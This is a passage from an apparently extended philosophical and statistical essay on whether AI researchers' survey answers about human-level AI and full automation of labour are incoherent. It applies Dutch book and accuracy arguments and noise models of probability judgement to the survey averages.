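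The theorem would matter little if coherent people were exposed to the same sure losses. Hájek compares this to the fact that everyone who violates the axioms will eventually die, which is no reason to obey them, since everyone who obeys them will die too. In 1955, John Kemeny and Lehman independently proved that no finite set of bets at coherent prices is certain to lose. Each bet a person accepts at coherent prices has an expected payoff of zero or more by her own probabilities. The expected payoff of several bets is the sum of their separate expected payoffs, so it is also zero or more, whereas a set of bets that lost money in every possible outcome would have a negative expected payoff.

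Both results assume that a person buys and sells at the same price. A different test, which belongs to the theory of imprecise credences, applies to someone whose buying and selling prices differ.

### The book against the worked respondent

The respondent buys her HLMI ticket for $0.50 and sells the FAOL ticket for $0.20. This is what she gains or loses:

| By 2047 | HLMI ticket | FAOL ticket | Total |
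|---|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | +$0.50 | −$0.80 | −$0.30 |
| Neither arrives | −$0.50 | +$0.20 | −$0.30 |
| Only FAOL arrives | −$0.50 | −$0.80 | −$1.30 |
| Only HLMI arrives | +$0.50 | +$0.20 | +$0.70 |

The entailment assumption rules out the last row, and she loses money in all the others. Her smallest loss, 30 cents, matches the −30% that her answers imply for FAOL without HLMI. If she also priced a ticket on FAOL without HLMI at, say, 10 cents, the bookmaker would sell her that ticket too, and she would lose exactly 40 cents in each of the three possible outcomes.

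If she had priced FAOL at 60 cents, no such book would exist. She could then give 50% to both arriving, 10% to FAOL alone and 40% to neither, which would make every trade at her prices fair. Similar probabilities work for any FAOL price from 50 cents up.

If HLMI could arrive without FAOL, the last row is possible again and she might make 70 cents. Someone who gives 30% to that outcome, 20% to both arriving and 50% to neither arriving has the respondent's credences, and for her the two trades together are a fair bet (0.3 × $0.70 − 0.7 × $0.30 = 0). There is evidence that competent readers take the question this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This reading conflicts with the survey's instruction to think of feasibility, but if these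 readers missed or discounted the instruction, some respondents probably did too.

Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes that a person is incoherent only if she would accept bets that together lose money under every interpretation of the claims involved. Logicians use a similar test for whether a set of sentences is inconsistent. The two-ticket book does not meet this standard, because the respondent may gain 70 cents if "task" is read narrowly enough to exclude some occupations. But the bookmaker can add a ticket that pays $1 if every occupation counts as a task in the sense of the HLMI question. HLMI together with that claim entails FAOL by logical form alone. If she pays t dollars for the extra ticket, her best total from the three trades is 0.70 − t dollars. At 95 cents, she loses at least 25 cents on every reading. Her answers therefore conflict by logic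 alone if she is more than 70% sure that occupations are tasks, but not if she is less sure. A bet on what a word covers would be hard to settle, but the 70% limit also follows directly from the axioms.

The disruption clause needs a similar adjustment. She gave HLMI 50% on the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so the matching trade is what de Finetti called a conditional bet, in which the bookmaker refunds her 50 cents if there is a major disruption. She then no longer faces a sure loss, because if there is a major disruption and FAOL does not arrive, she has her 50 cents back and keeps the 20 cents she was paid for the FAOL ticket.

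To restore the Dutch book, the bookmaker also sells her half a ticket on there being no major disruption. If she gives that an 80% chance, the half-ticket costs her 40 cents and pays 50 cents if there is none. She then loses 20 cents if there is no disruption and either both milestones arrive or neither does, or if there is a disruption and no FAOL. She loses more in every other case. The 20 cents matches the 20 points of her conflict that the clause leaves unexplained when she gives no disruption 80%. If she gives it 40% or less, there is no Dutch book.

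### Why a sure loss might be irrational

None of this shows yet that she has done anything wrong. Hájek sets out the argument that is supposed to show it roughly as follows:

1. A person's credences match her betting prices.
2. If her prices violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses money whatever happens, and if they obey the axioms, none does.
3. If there is such a set of bets, she is open to a sure loss at the hands of a bookmaker.
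4. Anyone open to a sure loss in this way is irrational.

Therefore, anyone whose credences violate the axioms is irrational. Hájek accepts the mathematics but reports objections to everything else.

Credences need not match betting prices, for the same reasons that the betting account of credence fails. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a reply that avoids this problem. It considers a double of the respondent who has exactly her credences but wants only money, values every dollar equally and always maximises expected utility. The double will trade at 50 and 20 cents, at least when the offer gives her no information, and she will lose for certain. Something about her is irrational. Her way of choosing is correct, and her love of money is odd but consistent, so the fault must be in her credences, which are the same as the respondent's. The reply assumes that whether credences are rational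 does not depend on what their owner wants. That seems right to many people, though Schwarz admits that much in the argument is open to challenge.

Another objection is that she might accept each bet but not both. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) gives the example of someone who has $2, needs $1 for the bus and would rather take a $6 taxi. He will risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on 6, and he will take the same bet on 5, but he reasonably refuses to take both, because if he lost both he would have to walk.

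Armendt's answer first measures payoffs in value instead of dollars, so that the walk home counts as part of the stake. Someone who still holds that two losses together are worse than the sum of the two should equally object to doubling the stake on a single bet, and so to the idea that she has one set of odds whatever the stakes. Armendt thinks she is then rejecting the Bayesian picture of belief altogether, and hasn't found a mistake in an argument that starts from it. He acknowledges that this doesn't deal with someone who values a package at more than the sum of its parts.

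The respondent's case does not require a package of bets. Suppose she is offered a single choice between a FAOL ticket and an HLMI ticket with a 5-cent charge. By her credences, the FAOL ticket is worth 20 cents and the HLMI ticket is worth 45 cents after the charge, so she takes the HLMI ticket. Under the entailment assumption, she ends up at least 5 cents worse off than if she had taken the FAOL ticket, whatever happens.

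The respondent could refuse to bet, and most people never meet a bookmaker of this kind. Hájek compares the mere possibility of a loss with the possibility of a painful death in Venice. You can avoid that death by never going to Venice, but its possibility is hardly a reason to stay at home. Incoherence may even be profitable. If the respondent reverses the two trades, buying the FAOL ticket for 20 cents and selling the HLMI ticket for 50, she gains at least 30 cents whatever happens. Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and at first sight it cancels out the Dutch book.

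He breaks the symmetry by noticing that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent person can make a sure gain if someone sells her tickets on rain and on no rain for 40 cents each. Sure gains are therefore open to everybody, but only incoherent people will accept a sure loss at prices that look fair or favourable to them. This restores the advantage of coherence, but it does not make an incoherent person any more likely to meet a bookmaker who would exploit her.

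Even a real financial loss might be the wrong sort of evidence about whether someone's beliefs are bad. David Christensen pointed out that if the "Bayesian Thought Police" tortured everyone who violated the probability axioms, violating them would be imprudent, but we would learn nothing about whether the beliefs themselves were bad. Whether a researcher's timeline makes sense is a question about her beliefs, and her vulnerability to a swindler seems irrelevant to that question.

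### The book as a dramatisation

Most present-day defenders of Dutch book arguments agree that losing money is not the real problem. Ramsey had said that the choices of a person who broke the laws of probability would depend on the form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". Brian Skyrms took this to be the real argument and the cunning bettor to be only an illustration. Armendt follows him, and describes the fault as giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing" at the same time, which he calls divided-mind inconsistency.

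The respondent values the same payoff twice, even though HLMI and FAOL are different milestones. Under the entailment assumption, a FAOL ticket pays exactly what an HLMI ticket and a ticket on FAOL without HLMI pay together. She values the FAOL ticket at 20 cents, but she must value the pair at 50 cents or more, because the HLMI ticket alone is worth 50 cents to her and the other ticket can't be worth less than nothing. The bookmaker buys the FAOL ticket from her at the lower price and sells her the pair at the higher one.

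In this version, it doesn't matter that she can decline the bets, because she values the ticket inconsistently whether or not anyone asks her to trade. Armendt also judges her more gently. He allows that an inconsistency can be minor, or that the situation may be so complicated that nobody could blame the person. He finds the flaw in her set of judgements, not necessarily in her.

Some violations of the axioms don't fit the description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she hasn't heard that anyone proved it, violates a strong form of the axioms without obviously evaluating anything twice. She might also be quite reasonable, since it would be strange to give an obscure mathematical truth a credence of 1 without evidence. The respondent's mistake, if she makes one, is less excusable because the step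 from "every task" to "every occupation" is short, though she may still have overlooked it.

A deeper worry is that Skyrms and Armendt describe an inconsistency in preferences, while we wanted to assess a belief. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, imagines agents who have opinions about the world but no preferences. If one of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with her beliefs, even though she has no evaluations of bets that could conflict. Christensen instead proposes that a credence of ½ "sanctions as fair" an even-money bet, meaning that it justifies regarding the bet as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the person is willing to bet. If someone's credences justify regarding each of several bets as fair, and anyone can work out in advance that the bets together lose money, something is wrong with the credences.

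Christensen offers this as intuitive support, not as a proof. He would need more than intuition to answer the criticism in the Stanford Encyclopedia that beliefs alone sanction no bets, since whether a bet is fair also depends on the bettor's preferences about money. The encyclopedia entry concludes only that, given idealised assumptions about how credences guide the evaluation of options, incoherence is a defect in a person's system of evaluation. This is probably as much as a betting argument can show. It applies fairly well to a researcher who means to use her timelines when she chooses projects or gives advice, but rather poorly to one who gave two answers and never thought about them again.

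### One bookmaker, two respondents

In AI Impacts' surveys nobody answered both questions, so a bookmaker would have to trade with two people. Suppose Ana gives HLMI by 2047 a 50% chance and Ben gives FAOL by 2047 a 20% chance. The bookmaker sells Ana a ticket that pays $1 if HLMI arrives by then for 50 cents, and buys a similar ticket on FAOL from Ben for 20 cents. If HLMI entails FAOL, as assumed, the bookmaker makes at least 30 cents. But Ana gains 50 cents if HLMI arrives by 2047, and Ben gains 20 cents if FAOL doesn't, so neither of them has accepted a sure loss.

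Two people who disagree about a probability can also be made to suffer a sure loss between them. If Ana gives rain 70% and Ben gives it 40%, a bookmaker can sell Ana a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 70 cents, buy the same ticket from Ben for 40 cents, and keep 30 cents whether or not it rains. Economists call this arbitrage. In an example from Christensen that Hájek reports, a married couple with conflicting opinions is jointly open to a Dutch book, though neither spouse need be irrational.

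The same applies to the survey as a whole. If the average answers for 2047 are near 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, a bookmaker who sold HLMI tickets to one group of respondents and bought as many FAOL tickets from the other would make about 30 cents per pair. His profit would show only that the groups' prices differ. The earlier argument from random assignment addresses whether any one person would quote both prices.

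Someone who adopts the published averages, however, is open to a sure loss. If a policy analyst uses a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 in one chapter of a plan and a 20% chance of FAOL by 2047 in another, the bookmaker can trade with her at both prices. Anyone who chooses which chapter she consults can also exploit her, since her decisions will depend on whether a problem is described to her in tasks or in occupations.

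A survey that asked each researcher both questions would avoid the problem of comparing different people's answers, provided she answered them close together. If she gave her HLMI answer in March and her FAOL answer in June, she might have changed her mind in between, and Armendt's norm covers only evaluations held at the same time. He doesn't think the few minutes between two questions matter, because beliefs usually last that long.

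On the fragmentation reading, a single respondent's fragments are rather like Ana and Ben, except that she would bear the whole loss.

### Accuracy without bets

Another argument for coherence doesn't depend on money or preferences. As Schwarz notes, de Finetti was again the first to make the underlying observation, and the philosopher James Joyce developed it in a 1998 paper on probabilism. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. The Brier score measures the error of a set of credences as the sum of their squared distances from these values. A credence of 0.5 in a true proposition has an error of 0.5², or 0.25.

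Compare the respondent's pair, 0.50 for HLMI and 0.20 for FAOL, with a pair that gives 0.35 to each:

| By 2047 | Error of (0.50, 0.20) | Error of (0.35, 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 |
| Neither arrives | 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 |
| Only FAOL arrives | 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89 | 0.1225 + 0.4225 = 0.545 |

The pair (0.35, 0.35) is closer to the truth than her own pair in all three outcomes. She can work this out today, knowing nothing about AI except that HLMI entails FAOL. If HLMI could arrive without FAOL, her own pair would be closer in that case, with an error of 0.29 against 0.545. The accuracy argument therefore depends on the entailment assumption, as the two-ticket book does.

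We can see why this works by plotting the HLMI credence on the horizontal axis and the FAOL credence on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them. The respondent's pair lies outside the triangle, below the diagonal. Moving it straight to the nearest point of the triangle, (0.35, 0.35), brings it closer to every corner. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared distance falls by exactly 0.045 for the two corners on the diagonal and by more for the third. From any point inside the triangle or on its edge, a move closer to one corner takes us further from another.

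This argument avoids the complaints about bookmakers and bus fares, but it depends on how we measure error. If we add up plain distances instead of squared ones, the respondent's pair and (0.35, 0.35) tie at 1.3 when both milestones arrive and at 0.7 when neither does, and no pair beats hers in every outcome. Defenders of the Brier score have a decent reason to prefer squares. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain who wanted to minimise her expected plain distance from the truth would do best to move to credence 1 without any new evidence. With squared distances, her expected error is lowest at 0.7, her current credence.

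The accuracy argument applies to separate people much as the betting argument does. Taken alone, Ana's 0.5 for HLMI has no alternative that is certain to be more accurate, because a higher number would be less accurate if HLMI doesn't arrive and a lower one would be less accurate if it does. The same is true of Ben's 0.2. A sure improvement is possible only if one person holds both numbers or if someone scores Ana and Ben as a team.

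### Which answer should go?

Both arguments imply that, if the respondent accepts the entailment assumption, she should not hold both answers as credences. Neither shows where the mistake is. She can raise FAOL to 50%, lower HLMI to 20%, or move both to 35%. By the converse theorem, a bookmaker could not guarantee her a loss after any of these changes.

The accuracy result alone doesn't show that she should choose 35%, because that figure comes from giving the two propositions equal weight. With equal weights, neither of the more one-sided changes beats her present answers in every outcome. If she moves to 50% for both, her error is larger than before if neither milestone arrives (0.50 against 0.29), and if she moves to 20% for both, it is larger if both arrive (1.28 against 0.89). But if errors about HLMI count four times as heavily, perhaps because she has thought harder about tasks than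 about occupations, the nearest coherent pair becomes (0.44, 0.44), and (0.35, 0.35) no longer beats her answers in every outcome. To decide between such changes, she has to go back to her reasons for thinking that machines will or won't be able to do these things by 2047. She could use a measure of incoherence to find how large a change she needs, but not to find whether her evidence supports a higher or lower probability.

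The arguments also don't show that an incoherent respondent has no credences. They assume that she has some, and criticise them. Someone who made up "50%" to get past the page is not open to a Dutch book, because she wouldn't trade at that price, and she has no belief whose accuracy we could score. A respondent could also avoid the criticism by leaving one of the boxes blank. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry doubts that people who avoid inconsistency by not forming an opinion are any more rational than those who respond to incomplete evidence and end up incoherent, which seems fair on a question as hard as this one.

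## Reading the answers as noisy reports of coherent credences

The betting and accuracy arguments are reasons not to hold both of the worked respondent's answers, but they don't show which answer is wrong. One way to go further is to treat the answers as measurements. When a surveyor measures the three angles of a triangular field, they rarely add up to exactly 180 degrees. He assumes that the field has a definite shape and that his readings contain small errors, so he looks for the triangle that fits them best.

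*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) applies this comparison to probabilities. In its model, a person has coherent credences but makes errors when she puts numbers on them. Her incoherent answers are then evidence about those credences, as the surveyor's readings are evidence about the field.

### Credence plus error

Write π for the respondent's credence in a proposition and q for the probability she states. The simplest version of the model is

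q = π + error.

The π's obey the probability axioms, but the q's need not. Lindley and colleagues add a coherent investigator with opinions about how well the respondent states her credences. The investigator can be a second person or the respondent herself, thinking more carefully.

In their internal approach, the investigator tries to recover π. He starts with a prior probability distribution over the possible values of π and updates it on the answers by Bayes' theorem:

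p(π | q) ∝ p(q | π) × p(π).

The term p(q | π) describes the errors. If they are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, and the investigator has no strong prior view about π, the best estimate is the least-squares one, the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest sum of squared differences from the answers.

In one case from Lindley and colleagues, a subject gave probabilities for five causes of his own death, and they added up to only 83%. If all five answers are assumed to have equal error, the repair adds 3.4 points to each to make up the missing 17. Lindley and colleagues also asked him for a range for each answer and took a wide range as a sign of a large error, so answers with wider ranges move further.

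In the external approach, the investigator instead wants to know whether the event will happen, and treats the answers as data about the world. Suppose someone gives 60% to an event and 30% to its not happening. With equal errors, measured in log-odds, the internal estimate of her credence is 65%. But an investigator who believes that she usually gives high numbers to things that happen can be more confident in the event than she is. In Lindley and colleagues' example, the investigator's probability is 77%.

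The external approach needs p(q | A), the chance of each possible answer q given that the event A will happen, and also the chance of each answer given that it won't. For rain, both can be estimated from a forecaster's record. HLMI hasn't arrived, so there is no such record for researchers' timelines, and an investigator would have to make these numbers up.

### Repairing the worked respondent's answers

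The internal approach is easy to apply to the worked respondent. Under the entailment assumption, her 0.50 for HLMI is too high for her 0.20 for FAOL, and the nearest coherent pair has equal values. Call the common value x. Under equal error, x minimises

(0.50 − x)² + (0.20 − x)²,

so x = 0.35, the pair that also beat her answers for accuracy. If the FAOL report has twice the standard error of the HLMI report, its variance is four times as large and it gets a quarter of the weight:

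x = (4 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.20) / 5 = 0.44.

Other assumptions about the errors give other repairs:

| Assumption about the errors | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Equal and independent, measured in log-odds | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| FAOL error twice as large | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| HLMI error twice as large | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| FAOL error twice as large, correlation 0.5 between the errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |

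The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Lindley and colleagues often prefer this scale because people's answers probably vary less near 0 and 1 than in the middle. The choice of scale makes little difference here, but the relative size of the errors matters a lot. In the last row, the FAOL answer gets no weight. The errors are likely to be correlated here, since a person would draw on the same considerations for both answers.

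A smaller complication is that entailment gives an inequality, whereas the examples in the paper involve equations, such as probabilities that must add up to 1. The least-squares pair is at the limit of what coherence allows and leaves no probability for FAOL arriving without HLMI. Averaging over all the coherent pairs that could have produced the respondent's answers leaves some. If each error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the averages are about 0.32 for HLMI and 0.38 for FAOL.

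So the repair depends on how precise each answer is. Lindley and colleagues point out that Leonard Savage noticed this problem in 1954. He observed that people who find an inconsistency keep the opinions they feel sure of and give up the ones they feel unsure of, and he complained that he could not make "sure" and "unsure" any less vague. In a companion report, *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, Brown and Lindley (1978) agree that incoherent judgements can be made coherent in indefinitely many ways, and that choosing one takes a further judgement about how precise each answer is. They suggest measuring precision by stability, meaning how far an answer would be likely to shift if the person thought about it more. Most people's 50% for a tossed coin is very stable, while their probability that a drawing pin will land on its head is not.

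AI Impacts could ask respondents to give a range around each probability, as the subject who estimated his causes of death did. Without these ranges, assuming equal error is only a convention. By giving its two framings equal weight in the combined forecast, AI Impacts in effect assumes that the answers to both are equally precise.

### What the "true" probabilities are

The internal approach works only if there is a π to recover. Lindley and colleagues compare π to the true score in the theory of mental tests, which a test-taker's actual score only approximates. Test theorists usually define a true score as the average a person would get over many independent repetitions of the test. But Lindley and colleagues note that repeated independent measurements of a credence are generally impossible, because people remember their earlier answers. So the definition that justifies talk of true scores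 isn't available for credences.

The paper describes π in two ways that may not be equivalent. When it introduces the internal approach, π is something the person already has, "in some sense", and the questioning distorts it. When it answers objections, the coherent investigator is the same person in a more reflective mood, perhaps with pencil and paper, who can find and remove her own inconsistencies. In that case π might be an opinion that she would form by thinking harder, and the original answers would not be reports of it. A field has its shape before a surveyor measures it, but someone who has never compared tasks with occupations could form any of several opinions once she does.

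Lindley and colleagues also raise the objection that it is odd to assume a coherent investigator when people are so plainly incoherent. If the investigator's judgements about the errors were incoherent too, someone else would have to repair them, and so on without end. They reply that coherence has to be assumed somewhere, and present their model as a compromise between theorists who assume people are coherent and empirical researchers who deny it.

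### Noise in the mind

Psychologists have models of where the errors come from. These are more ambitious than least squares, because they also make predictions about what the errors look like. An early version is due to Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu (1994). As Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, set it out,

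R = g(X, E),

where R is the reported probability, X is the person's underlying confidence, E is a random error and g is a function that increases with X. Error can arise when she searches her memory, or when she turns her opinion into a number.

Random error in reporting is enough to make a perfectly calibrated person look biased. Suppose her underlying confidence in a long list of statements is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, equally often, and the statements in each group are true exactly that often. Each report has a one-third chance of being one step too high and a one-third chance of being one step too low, except that she never goes beyond 10% or 90%. Of the statements she rates at 90%, two-thirds really belong at 90% and one-third at 70%, so about 83% are true and she looks overconfident. But her reports on the statements that belong at 90% also average about 83%, which makes her look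 underconfident. Erev and his colleagues were interested in this paradox because researchers who sorted their data the first way had tended to find overconfidence, while those who sorted it the second way had found underconfidence.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, give a more specific model. To judge how probable an event is, a person goes through m remembered episodes, each with a mark to show whether the event occurred, and reports the fraction marked "yes". She misreads any given mark with probability d. If the true fraction is p, then on average she correctly reads 1 − d of the pm "yes" marks and misreads d of the (1 − p)m "no" marks as "yes". Her average report is

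p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

With d = 0.1, she reports an event with p = 0.9 at 82% on average, and one with p = 0 at 10%. She reports an event with p = 0.5 at 50% on average, whatever d is. Random misreadings therefore pull her average reports towards 50%, even though she is equally likely to misread a mark in either direction. If d is 0.5, her reading of a mark is independent of what it shows, and her average report is 50% for every event.

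The Bayesian sampler of Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater (2020) reaches the same averages by a different route. Here a person imagines or recalls N instances without misreading them, and S of them contain the event. Since N is small, she hedges by adding some imaginary instances of each kind, and reports (S + β) / (N + 2β). Her average report is

[N / (N + 2β)] p + β / (N + 2β),

which is the previous formula with d = β / (N + 2β). Someone who imagines four futures, all with the event, and uses β = 1 will say 5/6, or 83%. The pull towards the middle is then a sensible correction for a small sample.

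This version suits AI timelines better, because nobody has memories of HLMI to count. A researcher might imagine a few futures and count those in which HLMI arrives by 2047. Counting makes her underlying credences coherent only if she also counts all those futures as FAOL futures. She may not do so if she hasn't noticed the connection between tasks and occupations, and then her underlying fractions can conflict even without noise.

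### Weather in Ireland

The conjunction fallacy, the best-known apparent violation of the probability axioms, has the same structure as the conflict between HLMI and FAOL. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is outspoken and was concerned with social justice as a student. Participants tended to rank "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first entails the second. In the first version of the experiment, separate groups ranked the two statements, much as separate groups of researchers were asked about HLMI and FAOL. In later versions everyone saw both, and in some of these more than 80% of participants got the order wrong.

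Noise can produce the conjunction fallacy, because random error will sometimes put the reports in the wrong order when the two underlying probabilities are close. If both statements are subject to the same error, this can happen at most half the time, so noise alone doesn't account for rates above 80%. Costello and Watts attribute these rates to confounding features of the Linda task, and report that rates fall to between 10% and 50% in studies that use bets or that offer "bank teller and not a feminist" as a further option.

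Their main evidence comes from combining people's answers so that the noise should cancel. For any two events, the axioms require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Noise shifts each of the four reports, but two are added and two are subtracted, so the d's cancel and the average should still be zero. In a first test, 83 people estimated the chances of events such as cloudy weather, frosty weather, and cloudy and frosty weather on a random day in Ireland, for 12 pairs of events. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, yet the combined expression averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale.

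A second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs of events, also used expressions in which the d's do not cancel. By the axioms, the chance of A, plus the chance of B without A, minus the chance of A or B, should be zero. With two reports added and one subtracted, noise should leave a surplus of d. Four such expressions averaged 25.4, 22.5, 26.5 and 26.2 points. Two others, which should leave 2d, averaged 48.7 and 52.7. A single d of about 0.25 therefore accounts for all six averages. Students whose answers implied a higher d also committed the conjunction fallacy more often (correlation 0.57), as one would expect if noise causes the fallacy.

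This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but one result is weaker than it looks. The second experiment included two expressions that should average zero. One averaged −3.9 and the other +3.8, and Costello and Watts report that together they average −0.01. If we treat the 594 values of each expression as independent, both averages are more than three standard errors from zero. The real standard errors may be larger, because each student supplied nine of the values. Still, the combined average is weak evidence that there is no error, since errors with opposite signs cancel.

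The experiments also don't show whether the pull towards 50% comes from misreading or hedging, since the Bayesian sampler gives the same averages. They do support a fairly strong pull. With d = 0.25, a student who "really" thinks an event is 90% likely would answer 70% on average.

### Noise in the survey answers

ESPAI contains direct evidence of noise, or at least of carelessness. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, for instance a lower chance of a milestone within 20 years than within 10. The team treated these answers as mistakes and deleted them. Seven of the 196 also gave probabilities that added up to 100% across the three dates, which suggests that they read the boxes as shares of a total. Least squares would have adjusted the other 189 participants' answers instead of deleting them. Assuming equal error, answers of 40%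 for 10 years and 30% for 20 years would both have become 35%.

Noise could also explain the answers of the hypothetical respondent in the worked example. In the first weather experiment, the four-report expression had a standard deviation of about 27 points, as it would if each report had an independent error with a standard deviation of about 14 points. The difference between two such reports has a standard deviation of about 19 points, so if she had the same credence in HLMI and FAOL, her reports would differ by at least 30 points in the wrong direction about 6% of the time.

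Random errors of 14 points would not explain the gap between the group averages. With groups as large as those in 2023, they would typically move that gap by about 0.6 of a point, whereas the shortfall is around 30 points. If every researcher had exactly equal credences in HLMI and FAOL, the averages would be very close together and equally likely to come out in either order. FAOL came out later in each of the first three waves, which would then happen only one time in eight.

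Håkan Nilsson and colleagues found an apparent problem with relying on averages. When people judged each probability twice, the averages of their two answers contained more conjunction fallacies than the single answers did. Costello and Watts trace this to rounding. Nilsson's participants could answer only in steps of 10%, so their single answers to the two statements often tied, which doesn't count as a fallacy. Averaging breaks ties, and does so in the wrong direction about half the time when the underlying probabilities are equal. In Costello and Watts's simulation, averaging raised the fallacy rate from 16% to 19%. This effect changes how often the order is wrong by any amount, but it can't produce a 30-point gap between averages of hundreds of people's answers.

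So unbiased errors average out over many respondents, but the systematic pull towards the middle that the psychological models describe does not. The remaining question is whether that pull could reverse the order of HLMI and FAOL.

It can't if each person's d is the same for both questions. Let respondent i have credences hᵢ in HLMI and fᵢ in FAOL by some year, with fᵢ ≥ hᵢ. Her average report for FAOL exceeds her average report for HLMI by

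(1 − 2dᵢ)(fᵢ − hᵢ),

which is never negative as long as dᵢ is at most 0.5. People can differ in how noisy they are, because the average of numbers that are never negative is never negative either. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so the average FAOL report should be at least as high as the average HLMI report, apart from sampling error. Noise shrinks the gap between the two but keeps its sign.

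The same goes for the general model R = g(X, E). Since g increases with X, a person with higher confidence in FAOL will report a higher probability for FAOL given the same error. If the errors have the same distribution for both questions, the averages keep their order, whatever shape g has.

### The 50% year and the framing gap

Noise doesn't explain the framing gap either, where the fixed-years answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away instead of 17. The only probability the noise formula doesn't change is 50%, so if a group's average credence reaches 50% in 17 years, its average report for 17 years should also be 50%, whatever d is.

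The pull does distort the rest of the curve, and the gamma fitting might spread the distortion to the middle. The HLMI question used horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years. (Other questions used 50 years instead of 40, a discrepancy that Grace and colleagues say began as a mistake in an earlier wave.) To check a typical case, suppose a researcher's credences for the three horizons are 15%, 50% and 90%, and d is 0.25. Her average reports are then 33%, 50% and 70%. A gamma curve with k of about 0.7 and θ of about 49 years fits these almost exactly, and its 50% year is still 20 years away.

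The tails, however, move a great deal. Her own curve reached 10% after about 8 years and 90% after 40, while the fitted curve reaches 10% in less than 2 years and 90% after about 87. Noise of this size would make researchers look far more uncertain than they are. It would make the early part of the published curves, including the 10% dates, too early and the late part too late.

Because real answers scatter around their averages, fitting a curve to each person's answers before taking the mean could shift the combined 50% year somewhat. Deleting the answers that fell over time may shift it a little too. These effects might account for a few years, but they would have to be large and occur in only one framing to double the waiting time.

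In the fixed-probabilities framing the respondent reports a year, so the formula doesn't apply directly. If she looks for the year at which HLMI feels 50% likely, noise in how likely it feels averages out at that point. If the error is in the years themselves, and is as likely to double her date as to halve it, the group's median answer stays roughly the same. Neither kind of noise explains why the fixed-years answers are later in wave after wave.

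### More noise on one question than the other

Costello and Watts admit that assuming the same error d for every event is somewhat unrealistic. A simple event may be easier to recall than a combination of events, and Zhu and his colleagues likewise allow smaller samples for complex events. So d might differ between the HLMI and FAOL questions.

Suppose that it does, and that the average reports for 2047 are 0.50 and 0.20. For FAOL,

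(1 − 2d)f + d = 0.20.

If d is 0, the average credence f is 0.20. If d is 0.1, f is 0.125, and if d is 0.2, f is 0. A larger d is impossible, since the average report can't be below d. This already rules out the 0.25 from the weather experiment. Whatever the noise, then, the average credence in FAOL is at most 0.20, and under the entailment assumption the average credence in HLMI is at most 0.20 as well. The HLMI reports must therefore satisfy

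(1 − 2d)h + d = 0.50, or (1 − 2d)(h − 0.50) = 0, with h no higher than 0.20.

The only solution is d = 0.5. The HLMI answers would be pure noise, unconnected to what anyone thinks about HLMI.

The exact FAOL figure doesn't matter, as long as it is below 50%. Between 2047 and 2116 the average HLMI report is above 50% and the average FAOL report is below it, and a pull towards 50% can't move an average from one side of 50% to the other. For those years d would have to be greater than 0.5, meaning that people misread their own memories more than half the time.

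Question-specific noise does better when both averages are below 50%. By linear interpolation between the published points, the average HLMI report for 2037 is about 30%, while the average FAOL report is 10%. If the FAOL answers contain no noise, a d of 0.25 in the HLMI answers, the value the students showed, would reconcile the two. FAOL answers might be less noisy because respondents had first answered questions about four occupations. But the required d rises to 0.5 for 2047 and above 0.5 for later years, although the same people answered the same question about all these years.

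The average answers could come from a mixture of researchers with different credences and noise levels. Suppose 20% of researchers are certain that both HLMI and FAOL will arrive by 2047 and report this without noise. The other 80% are certain that neither will, but answer with a d of 0.375 about HLMI and 0 about FAOL. The average reports are then 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, and everyone's credences are coherent. So noise could in principle fit the data for that year without overwhelming everyone's HLMI answers. But this requires most researchers to be very noisy about tasks and not at all about occupations, and only those who expect HLMI to answer about it without noise.

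Noise is still a good explanation for some differences between surveys. Grace and colleagues mention a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question. Those who first saw example odds for rare events gave much lower numbers. Noise can matter that much for tiny probabilities, though not for probabilities around 50%. A person who thinks a catastrophe has one chance in a million, and whose d is 0.01, will report about 1% on average, so a format that reduced her errors would greatly lower her answer.

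### A bias for each wording

Someone who believes that researchers have coherent credences can give up on random noise and say that each wording adds a bias of its own. Hearing about "every task" may make people think of benchmarks and recent progress, and so push their answers up. Hearing about "occupations" may make them think of surgeons and push their answers down. The model becomes

q = π + b + error,

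where b depends on the wording. This can accommodate every result in the survey. Lindley and colleagues allow for it as an extension of their own model, which in its basic form assumes that errors average out to zero.

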